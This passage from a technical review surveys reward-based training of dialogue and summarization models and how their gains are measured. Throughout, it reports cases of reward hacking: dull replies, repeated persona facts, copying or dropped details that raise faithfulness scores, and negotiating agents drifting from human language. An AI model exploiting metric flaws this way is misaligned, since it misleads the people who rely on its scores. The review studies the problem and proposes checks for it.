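| Best match for each word vector | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Other half of the raters | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that noisy ratings weren't the problem. With 100 replies per dataset, a correlation below about 0.2 could be chance, so none of the scores clearly correlated with the ratings on Ubuntu, and ROUGE-L didn't on Twitter either. BLEU-2 did best on Twitter, but its correlation fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words like "the", so part of the agreement had come from words that carry little meaning. The embedding scores used fixed word vectors, which are cruder than BERTScore's, but a better measure of similarity would still give a lower score to a good reply that says something different from the reference.

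A policy trained on overlap with one reference would probably also write dull replies. It has no access to the reference when it writes, so it scores best with words that appear in many possible replies. By the break-even rule for F1, adding a word to a reply that scores 0.2 raises the expected score if the word has more than a 10% chance of matching. "I" and "you" meet that threshold after almost any message, but "Turing" doesn't. This is a prediction, because none of the dialogue experiments below used overlap as the only reward.

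### Rewards for keeping a conversation going

Supervised dialogue models already had a habit of answering "I don't know what you are talking about", which is common in training data and fits almost any message. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, designed a reward to discourage this. For a reply a, it has three parts:

ease of answering: r₁ = −(1/|S|) Σₛ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

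information flow: r₂ = −log cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁)

coherence: r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | p, q) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

S is a list of eight dull replies, and each N is a length in words. A reply scores well on r₁ if a supervised model assigns low probability to dull answers to it. In r₂, the two vectors represent the same speaker's last two turns, so repetition lowers the reward. In r₃, q is the message being answered and p is the turn before it. This reward is higher when the reply is probable given both, and when a second model assigns high probability to q given the reply. The total reward is 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃.

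Two copies of the model talked to each other for up to five turns, and REINFORCE raised the total reward over the conversation. Judges then compared the resulting model with the one it started from, which had been trained mainly for coherence.

| Comparison | Reward-trained model preferred | Starting model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply, overall | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single reply, easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
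| Whole conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

So the reward barely improved individual replies but greatly improved conversations. The starting model was easy to beat because it got stuck repeating itself. In one printed example, both speakers say "See you later" until the end. The conversations were between two copies of a model, and nobody tested whether a person would enjoy talking to one.

The trained model tended to end its turns with a question, such as "I'm 16, why are you asking?" This is a natural way to raise r₁, and it may also have appealed to the judges. Because r₂ compares only a speaker's last two turns, it does not penalize longer loops. In one conversation, the two speakers kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The r₂ reward is 0.11 when the cosine similarity between the two turns is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1, so a turn unrelated to the speaker's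 last one earns the most. Li and colleagues did see the model wander off topic, and they describe a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

### Learning from how people react

Rewards can also come from the user's behavior. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, recorded 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 bots. Their reward combined the user's positive sentiment, any improvement in it, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, and laughter (occurrences of "ha"). It also rewarded the bot for similarity to the user's message and for asking questions, where a question word scored 0.5 and a question mark another 0.5.

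Training used only these recorded exchanges and relied on Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each possible next word would lead to. Without a KL penalty, the bot asked a question every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. The reward had no term for the length of the bot's own turns, so the long turns may be a fault of the training method, since Q-learning on a fixed record tends to overestimate the value of words it has little data about.

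With a KL penalty, the bots used more natural language and became polite and cheerful. Crowd workers chatted with each bot and rated it from 1 to 7. Average quality was 1.87 without the penalty and between 2.33 and 2.60 for three versions with it, and fluency rose from 2.36 to between 3.24 and 3.73, but these are still poor ratings. The trained bots got more positive reactions from people than the model they had started from, but no better ratings for quality. Cheerful words can draw cheerful answers without improving the conversation. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards don't fully capture what makes a conversation good.

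They also trained bots on one signal at a time. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment got the highest quality rating (2.47) and the one rewarded for laughter got one of the lowest (1.96), but the margins of error are 0.3 to 0.4 points. With new users, only the bots rewarded for sentiment and for asking questions clearly increased the signal they were trained on. A bot fully controls whether it asks questions, but there were probably too few recorded conversations to teach it how to make people laugh or write more.

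### The return of "I don't know"

A reward with many terms can still lead to dull replies. In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reply to Reddit comments, using the sum of five automatic scores as the reward. The scores covered fluency, safety, engagement, the estimated chance of upvotes, and the use of unusual words within each reply. The team compared PPO, which trains on the model's own replies, with their method A-LoL, which trains on existing human replies that score higher than expected.

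| Training | Total | Fluency | Safety | Engagement | Upvotes | Unusual words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| PPO | 3.06 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 5.8 |
| A-LoL | 3.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 15.9 |

The PPO model scored lower on engagement and upvotes but higher on the other three measures. It replied to quite different comments with "I'm not sure what you mean" or "I don't know what this means". The ratio of distinct three-word sequences to total words in its replies fell from 0.61 to 0.03. The fifth score couldn't detect this repetition because it measured each reply separately.

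A-LoL got a higher total reward with varied replies than PPO did with these dull ones, so the collapse happened partly because PPO failed to find higher-scoring replies. PPO's settings had been chosen for a different task. Baheti and colleagues report only automatic scores for this comparison.

### Agreeing with a persona

In PersonaChat, each speaker has a persona of four or five short facts, such as "I'm 40 years old". A chatbot with that persona shouldn't say it is 50. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) treats detecting such mistakes as an entailment problem and compares the reply with a persona fact.

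Rewarding a reply for being entailed by a persona differs from rewarding a summary for being entailed by its source, because a good reply often has nothing to do with the persona. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used an entailment classifier and found that human replies in PersonaChat matched a persona fact 48% of the time and contradicted one 1% of the time. The rest were neutral. A reward for entailment discourages these ordinary replies, while a reward that only penalized contradictions could be maximized by replying "That's nice".

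Song and colleagues trained a recurrent network with the reward

R = 0.4 × P(human-written) + 0.6 × (highest entailment − highest contradiction)

The highest values are taken across the persona's facts. The first term comes from a second classifier, which learns during training to tell the model's replies from human ones. All versions also kept a likelihood loss. In the table, a separate entailment classifier evaluates the replies, and lower perplexity indicates better fluency.

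| Training | Entailed | Contradicting | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.2% | 12.1% | 34.5 |
| Consistency reward alone | 17.1% | 7.2% | 41.3 |
| Both rewards | 19.1% | 5.6% | 29.9 |

The consistency reward alone made replies more consistent but less fluent, and the ratio of distinct word pairs fell by more than a third. Adding the second reward fixed both problems. Five judges rated 38% of the final model's replies relevant and informative, compared with 29% for a similar supervised model. Song and colleagues also had the judges label replies for consistency, but the judges labeled most of the sample neutral and the differences between models weren't significant, so the labels didn't confirm the gain in consistency.

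Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, got clearer human results. They started from a pretrained transformer, and for a persona with n facts their consistency reward was

R₁ = (1/n) Σ [P(entailment) − 2 P(contradiction)]

This formula averages over facts, so mentioning a second fact can raise the reward further, whereas Song and colleagues' formula counts only the best match. Neither formula uses the rest of the conversation, so a reply gets the same reward however often the model repeats it.

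When trained on R₁ alone, the model recited its persona repetitively. With a persona that repaired planes for a living, it kept saying "i also fix airplanes", and with one that liked hunting, it repeated the word "hunting" several times in every reply. The classifier found entailment in 34% of the fact-reply pairs, or about one and a half facts per reply, and 36% of the words were repeats. A model trained only for fluency rarely expressed its persona. Contradictions fell to 0.2%, but over 99% of pairs were neutral, meaning the reply neither entailed nor contradicted the fact.

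The full reward gave R₁ a weight of 0.4 and added terms for similarity to the last message, fluency and avoiding repeated words. Seven judges compared the model trained on this reward with the supervised one on 100 replies each.

| Training | Consistent | Neutral | Contradicting | Plausibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 43.7% | 38.6% | 17.7% | 3.33 |
| Full reward | 52.7% | 33.3% | 14.0% | 3.50 |

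Plausibility covered grammar, coherence and repetition, so the gain in consistency didn't make the language worse. But the judges were told to call a reply consistent only if it was relevant to a persona fact and contradicted nothing, so a model can score as more consistent by mentioning its persona more often. The drop in contradictions is better evidence of improvement, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The judges also didn't rate how interesting the replies were. The trained model still made glaring errors, such as "i like to go to church to sing with my wife" from a speaker who didn't believe in God and whose wife had left.

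Even with the full reward, the classifier labeled 83% of pairs neutral, far more than the judges did. Mesgar and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's lack of common sense, but much of the gap may come from how the labels were counted. The judges labeled each reply once, against the whole persona, while the classifier labeled it against each fact separately. If a reply matches one fact out of five, a judge labels it consistent, but the classifier labels four of the five pairs neutral.

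Both experiments trained on one reply at a time, whereas *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PPO on whole conversations in which a language model plays a human user. After each turn, a language-model judge gives a reward between 0 and 1 for consistency, for example with the persona or the speaker's earlier lines. The paper reports significantly less inconsistency than with supervised training or prompting. The method needs no human labels, so it is cheap to scale, but nothing in the reward corrects the judge's mistakes. A speaker can also stay consistent with its earlier lines by repeating them or saying little that could be checked, so a drop in inconsistency is more convincing if people also find the conversations worth having.

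### Keeping to a document

In the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, one speaker answers questions using a sentence from Wikipedia. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, found that 71% of these human-written replies contained something the sentence didn't support, often an invented personal experience. They had workers rewrite the replies without copying the sentence, then trained models on the new replies using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. They also collected human ratings, which the reward experiments mostly lack.

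In the table, the critic is a classifier trained on the original and rewritten replies, and Q² is the question-answering scorer for dialogue. Three people judged 200 replies from each model. They rated how cooperative and engaging a reply was, from 1 to 4, only if they found it faithful.

| Training of T5 | Unsupported, people | Unsupported, critic | Q² | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
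| Original replies | 55.8% | 46.5% | 75.2 | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Original, control codes | 44.2% | 45.2% | 76.2 | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| Rewritten replies | 23.2% | 4.3% | 79.5 | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| Rewritten, control codes | 20.8% | 5.7% | 81.5 | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| Rewritten, contrastive loss | 19.9% | 1.4% | 80.9 | 3.79 | 2.60 |

The control codes are the closest thing here to an automatic reward. During training, they label each reply by its entailment, its word overlap with the document and its objectivity. When the model is used, the developer requests high values. This made replies more faithful, but they also copied more and became about a point less cooperative on both datasets. The contrastive loss, which teaches the model to tell faithful replies from corrupted ones, did not have these drawbacks.

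Neither Q² nor the critic would be a safe reward. Human judges found that rewriting the training data cut unsupported replies by more than half, but Q² rose by only 4 points. Dziri and colleagues suspect that Q² misses replies that are only partly unsupported. *Q²* (2021) had suggested using the score to improve dialogue models, but left that to future work. The critic accepted nearly every reply from the models trained on rewritten data, although people found about a fifth of them unsupported. It may partly have learned to recognize the style of the rewriting, because most of its faithful examples were rewritten replies and all its unfaithful ones were originals.

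Baheti and colleagues trained a small dialogue model on the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies, using this critic as a reward together with scores for fluency, engagement and diversity. With the best version of A-LoL, the critic's average score rose from 0.64 to 0.91. Density, the typical length of copied spans, fell from 5.4 to 3.4, so the model wasn't just copying more. Another method, GOLD, raised the critic's score to 0.79 and density to 7.3, so the same reward can lead to more copying or less, depending on the training method.

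The A-LoL replies were also a quarter shorter, and no one rated them. Their total reward, 2.88, was higher than the 2.76 that Dziri and colleagues' human-written replies received. The people who wrote those replies were careful to stay faithful, so the model probably hadn't really surpassed them.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, trained GPT-2 models with PPO, using a consistency classifier and a KL term in the reward. They report significant improvements in automatic and human evaluations. The human ratings are the better evidence, because the entailment models behind some of the automatic scores were trained on the same three datasets as the reward classifier, and two other scores rise when a reply copies its document. No dialogue experiment here is as informative as Roit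 and colleagues' work on summaries, which also tracked length, copying and dropped details.

### When the goal is a good deal

Some dialogues have a result that a program can score, such as the value of the items a negotiator ends up with. Scoring the result avoids having to judge the conversation itself, but it leaves the wording unconstrained. Two agents that train together can start using phrases that help them score well but mean nothing to a person.

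*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) ran into this drift from human language with agents that bargained over a set of items. To counter it, the paper trained one agent against a fixed copy of the supervised model. That copy had learned only from human negotiations, so strange messages were unlikely to win a good deal. Training for the goal made the agents much better negotiators than supervised training alone, but the paper still lists more varied language "without diverging from human language" as future work.

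Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained a model that first chooses a code representing what to say, then uses a decoder to turn the code into words. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of code, so the decoder keeps the language it learned from people. Chen and Bansal had similarly protected their summaries by freezing the part of their model that rewrote sentences. Zhao and colleagues' method outperformed methods that apply the reward to every word, both on negotiation and on a set of travel and booking dialogues.

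## Can a gain be trusted when it is measured with the optimized metric?

A gain on the optimized metric can be real, but nobody can tell from that metric alone how much of it is real. Training makes high-scoring text more common, including text that the metric overrates, and all of it raises the average score.

An evaluation is circular when it measures a gain with the metric that training optimized, or with one that shares its errors. Reusing the same scorer is the most circular option. A different scorer is better, but it may have learned from similar data or work in a similar way. A language-model judge usually has less in common with the reward, unless the reward is also a language model. Human raters have the least in common with it, though they can share a bias with it, such as a preference for longer summaries.

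### How much does selection inflate a score?

Suppose a metric's score is M = Q + E, where Q is the quality of an output and E is the metric's error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A system samples 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest M.

1. M has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so M rises by 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55.
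2. Q and E contribute equally to the variance of M, so on average each accounts for half of the rise. Quality rises by 1.77 and so does the error.
3. A second metric scores the same output as Q + E′, where E′ also has a variance of 1 and correlates with E at 0.5. When E rises by 1.77, E′ rises on average by half as much, 0.89. The second metric therefore rises by 1.77 + 0.89 = 2.66.

The second metric took no part in the selection, yet it overstates the gain in quality by 50%. In general it rises by 1.77 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the errors:

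| Correlation between errors | Rise in the second metric | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same metric) | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| −0.5 | 0.89 | 1.77 |

As the last row shows, a held-out metric can also understate a gain. ROUGE can do this when a model stops inventing details like those in the references.

Estimating ρ requires human ratings, because comparing the two metrics on ordinary outputs doesn't reveal it. In the example, their scores correlate at 0.75, but so would the scores of two metrics whose errors are unrelated and each have a variance of 1/3. With unrelated errors, the second metric would measure the gain correctly.

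The model also understates the problem. Best-of-100 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of only 3.6, and when errors are normally distributed, quality always rises with the score. Reinforcement learning can optimize much further and favor rare outputs with very large scoring errors, so that quality falls while the score rises.

### Does a related metric give the same answer?

The clearest measurements come from translation. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, had a translation model write 20 candidates for each sentence, then used a metric to choose one. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to score translations, while chrF counts shared character sequences. These are the results for English to Chinese:

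| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Choosing translations with either neural metric raised that metric, lowered the other slightly and lowered chrF a lot. On the other three language pairs, both neural metrics rose. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because scores for individual translations showed that choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though less than choosing with COMET did. The two metrics correlate at 0.75, as in the example above.

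A translation system that chose its outputs with COMET entered a 2024 competition covering 11 language pairs. It came first on every pair in the organizers' automatic ranking, which used two other neural metrics, but it did not come first on every pair in the human ranking.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that learns how COMET relates to other metrics on translations from systems that didn't optimize it, then predicts the COMET score the optimized system would normally get. The correction hardly improved agreement with human rankings, from 0.8277 to 0.8278 over all pairs of systems and from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest. Some other choices of input metrics worked better, reaching 0.866 at best, but a team without human ratings wouldn't know which to choose.

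### Reported gains and human judgments

Few summarization experiments report both the optimized metric and human ratings for the same models. The first row of this table shows the 2017 summarizer trained on ROUGE-L alone. The other rows show Roit and colleagues' XSum models, all compared with the same supervised model.

| Training | Optimized metric | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L reward | ROUGE-L: 35.5 to 39.1 (+3.6) | Readability, out of 10: 6.8 to 4.2 (−2.6) |
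| Entailment reward, weak KL penalty | Entailment rate: 63.9 to 94.7 (+30.7) | Fully supported: 27.3% to 56.6% (+29.3) |
| Entailment reward, stronger KL penalty | Entailment rate: 63.9 to 83.2 (+19.2) | Fully supported: 27.3% to 39.0% (+11.7) |
| Supervised, data filtered by entailment | Entailment rate: 63.9 to 74.5 (+10.6) | Fully supported: 27.3% to 31.3% (+4.0) |

The second row shows that a gain can be real even when the score itself is inflated. The entailment rate suggests that about 5% of the trained model's summaries are unsupported, but human raters put the figure at 43%. That gap of 38 points was already 37 points before reinforcement learning. Most of it therefore comes from the raters' stricter standard and from errors the classifier had always missed, rather than from the model exploiting the classifier.

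Training removed 85% of the unsupported summaries by the classifier's count, but 40% by the raters' count. A claim that training "eliminated most hallucinations" would therefore be true only on the optimized metric.

The human gain was 95% of the reported gain with the weak penalty, 61% with the stronger one and 38% with filtering. These percentages don't establish that harder optimization makes the metric more trustworthy, because the human figures come from 100 summaries per model and each change has a margin of error of at least 7 points. The true effect of filtering could range from a slight loss to the full reported gain of 10.6 points.

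Q², the held-out question-answering scorer, rose by 13.8 points with the weak penalty. This supports the claim that the summaries improved, but it doesn't measure how much, because Q² and the entailment rate are on different scales. Dividing each gain by the spread of that metric's scores would make the gains easier to compare.

In a more circular comparison from the same paper, Roit and colleagues used only automatic scores to test their entailment-trained model against the Reddit summarizer trained on human preferences. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, their model led by 3.5 points on the entailment rate but by only 0.7 on Q². On Reddit posts, their model led by 4.8 and 3.4 points respectively, but the other model's summaries were 40% longer, which gave them more room for errors. These results weakly support the suggestion that a general entailment reward can beat one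 learned from people's preferences.

### Faithfulness claims with little or no human checking

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) pointed out this problem in earlier work, noting that Pasunuru and Bansal had introduced an entailment reward, and Arumae and Liu a question-answering reward, without testing whether the rewards made summaries more faithful.

Chen and colleagues took more precautions than most. They trained on their own fast version of VeriScore, in which Llama-3.3-70B extracts and checks the claims, and tested with the original software, which uses two other models fine-tuned for those jobs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged overall quality in training, and GPT-4o judged it in the test. Precision still rose by 23 points, so the policy probably learned more than the quirks of one checker. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure,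 so both penalize true claims that are hard to find online.

Chen and colleagues left out human checks because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 per response. At that price, though, checking 100 responses from each of two models would cost $800. If the standard deviation of precision across responses were 25 points, the difference between the two models' averages would have a standard error of 3.5 points. That would be small enough to tell whether most of a 23-point gain was real.

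In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) built preference pairs using SBERTScore, which compares sentence embeddings of the summary and the source, and SummaC, an entailment scorer. They kept a pair only if both scorers favored the same summary, then trained with DPO. On XSum, a BART model's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 and its FactCC score from 65.7 to 83.3.

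Neither AlignScore nor FactCC was used in training, but both have much in common with SummaC. AlignScore and SummaC also share known faults, since an empty phrase raises both. If shared errors explained the whole gain, training on SummaC alone should raise AlignScore more than training on SBERTScore alone. It did for BART on XSum (79.7 against 71.4) but not on Reddit posts (91.3 against 94.0), so shared errors probably don't explain the whole gain.

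GPT-4o-mini then compared the overall quality of summaries written before and after training, for 500 documents from each dataset. The trained models won between 39.0% and 51.4% of comparisons, and fewer than half in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. In its explanations, GPT-4o-mini favored the more detailed summaries. Ye and colleagues call those details excessive and say that their models drop some details to reduce the risk of errors. This could be good editing or the familiar exploit of leaving out content to raise the score, and measuring recall would help to tell which.

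In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) trained a model without using a scorer. They treated summaries from beam search, which looks for the most probable text, as preferred and random samples as rejected. On Reddit posts, their model had an AlignScore of 91.6, compared with 88.1 for one trained on human preferences.

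Choi and colleagues had people compare two models' summaries of 100 posts. The new model's summary scored clearly higher on AlignScore for 50 of the posts, and the other model's did for the other 50. People chose the new model's summary 51 times. This doesn't show whether its AlignScore advantage was worth anything, because raters who agreed perfectly with AlignScore would have chosen the new model 50 times. The raters' agreement with AlignScore, on 69 of the 100 posts, is more informative. Later rounds of the same training made the summaries more extractive, so some of the further gain in AlignScore probably came from copying.

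### What did later human ratings find?

Some of the missing checks came later. For *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated 16 neural systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale from 1 to 5. Their consistency ratings measured factual agreement with the article. One of the systems, Improve-abs, extended the 2017 ROUGE-trained summarizer with a reward for new wording.

| System | Rewards | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency |
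|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | none | 4.65 | 3.29 | 4.79 |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | ROUGE, key phrases, entailment | 4.82 | 3.44 | 4.86 |
| Chen and Bansal | ROUGE, for choosing sentences | 4.67 | 2.38 | 4.50 |
| Improve-abs | ROUGE, new wording | 3.27 | 2.28 | 3.65 |
| BART | none | 4.94 | 4.18 | 4.90 |

Pasunuru and Bansal's summaries were slightly more consistent than those of See and colleagues' copying model, but three rewards could have caused the difference. Several models trained without any reward scored higher on consistency than both.

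The ratings of Chen and Bansal's system are more surprising. In their own evaluation, raters had found its summaries about as readable as those of the copying model, but the experts rated it almost a point lower on coherence, which covers how well the sentences fit together. The original question about readability may not have drawn raters' attention to coherence.

Improve-abs was rated worst of all 16 systems on every question. Its reward for new wording may have led to made-up content, though its design also differed from the others in other ways.

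These ratings are also imperfect. The experts' agreement was initially 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.71 after they reviewed their largest disagreements, but they could see each other's scores during the review, so some may have conformed. Five crowd workers also rated every summary, and their average scores barely correlated with the experts'. Roit and colleagues' raters had passed a short training round, but all three agreed on whether the summary was supported in only 60% of the examples.

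### Can a language model replace the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to decide whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. The judge and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the remaining people.

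Suppose three people answer "supported", "supported" and "unsupported", and the judge answers "supported". When the third person is left out, the judge agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge wins. When the first person is left out, the judge ties with that person because they gave the same answer. The judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the people, after a small allowance for being cheaper. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

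Nine of the ten datasets in the paper had at least one model that passed. On the *SummEval* ratings, however, GPT-4o passed for coherence but failed for fluency, relevance and consistency, the property that most factual rewards are supposed to improve. The experts had partly reconciled their scores, which may have made them unusually hard to beat, and newer models might do better.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) compares judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on as many as 29%.

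Mistakes like these don't necessarily inflate a gain. If a judge mislabels a share ε of sentences, supported and unsupported alike, and the true share of supported sentences is p, the judge reports

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A change in p is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.12, a true gain of 20 points looks like 15, and with ε = 0.29 it looks like 8. Random mistakes make a judge understate gains, but it overstates a gain when training increases the kinds of errors it misses.

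Ramprasad and Wallace found evidence that different scorers miss the same errors. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, then sorted summaries by how well it predicted their labels. All six scorers they tested, including GPT-4o-mini, were less accurate on the summaries that the classifier confidently got wrong. Some of those summaries may have had wrong human labels, which would make every scorer look worse. But if word overlap causes errors in both the reward and the judge, a policy can exploit those errors without either score revealing the problem.

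A judge is also no longer independent once it has been used to optimize a system. When Pombal and colleagues chose Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a language model built for grading, the average Prometheus grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Choosing with another judge, InstructScore, also raised the Prometheus grade slightly, to 3.66, and again lowered COMET.

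### A sound protocol

No single measurement solves these problems, but a team can combine several:

- Keep one metric out of the whole process, including the choice of settings and checkpoints. Picking the best of ten checkpoints with a metric selects for its errors too. For an entailment reward, a question-answering scorer is a reasonable choice.
- Have people compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. Ask about faithfulness, content and readability separately, since an overall preference can hide factual errors. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a BART model trained on overall human preferences had an AlignScore 11.8 points lower than the supervised model.
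- Report length and copying, and compare the model with others that match it on both. Ladhak and colleagues' trade-off curve does this for copying.
- Measure recall, for example by checking whether readers can answer questions about the source's main points from the summary.
- Repeat the human comparison at several strengths of optimization. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, people rated the model with the weaker KL penalty as more faithful, so there was no sign yet that optimization had gone too far.

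The human comparison needs to be larger than most published ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two rates near 50%, a team needs almost 400 summaries from each model. With 100, it can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points. Rating each of the 800 summaries three times takes 2,400 ratings. At three minutes each, that is 120 hours, or $1,440 at the $12 an hour crowd workers earned for *SummEval*. Experts would cost more, but training can be expensive too. Reinforcement learning for the larger Reddit summarizer trained on human preferences took about 320 GPU-days.

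A judge can make a small human sample go further. The judge labels all the outputs, people label a random subset, and the corrected rate is

judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the subset)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of a model's summaries before training and 90% after, and people also check a subset of each. On the subset from before training, the judge accepts 69% and people accept 55%, so the judge's overall rate is corrected down by 14 points to 56%. On the subset from after training, the judge accepts 91% and people accept 70%, so the overall rate is corrected down by 21 points to 69%. The corrected gain is 13 points instead of 20. The team has to check outputs from both models because a correction estimated before training would miss any judge errors that the policy has since learned to exploit.
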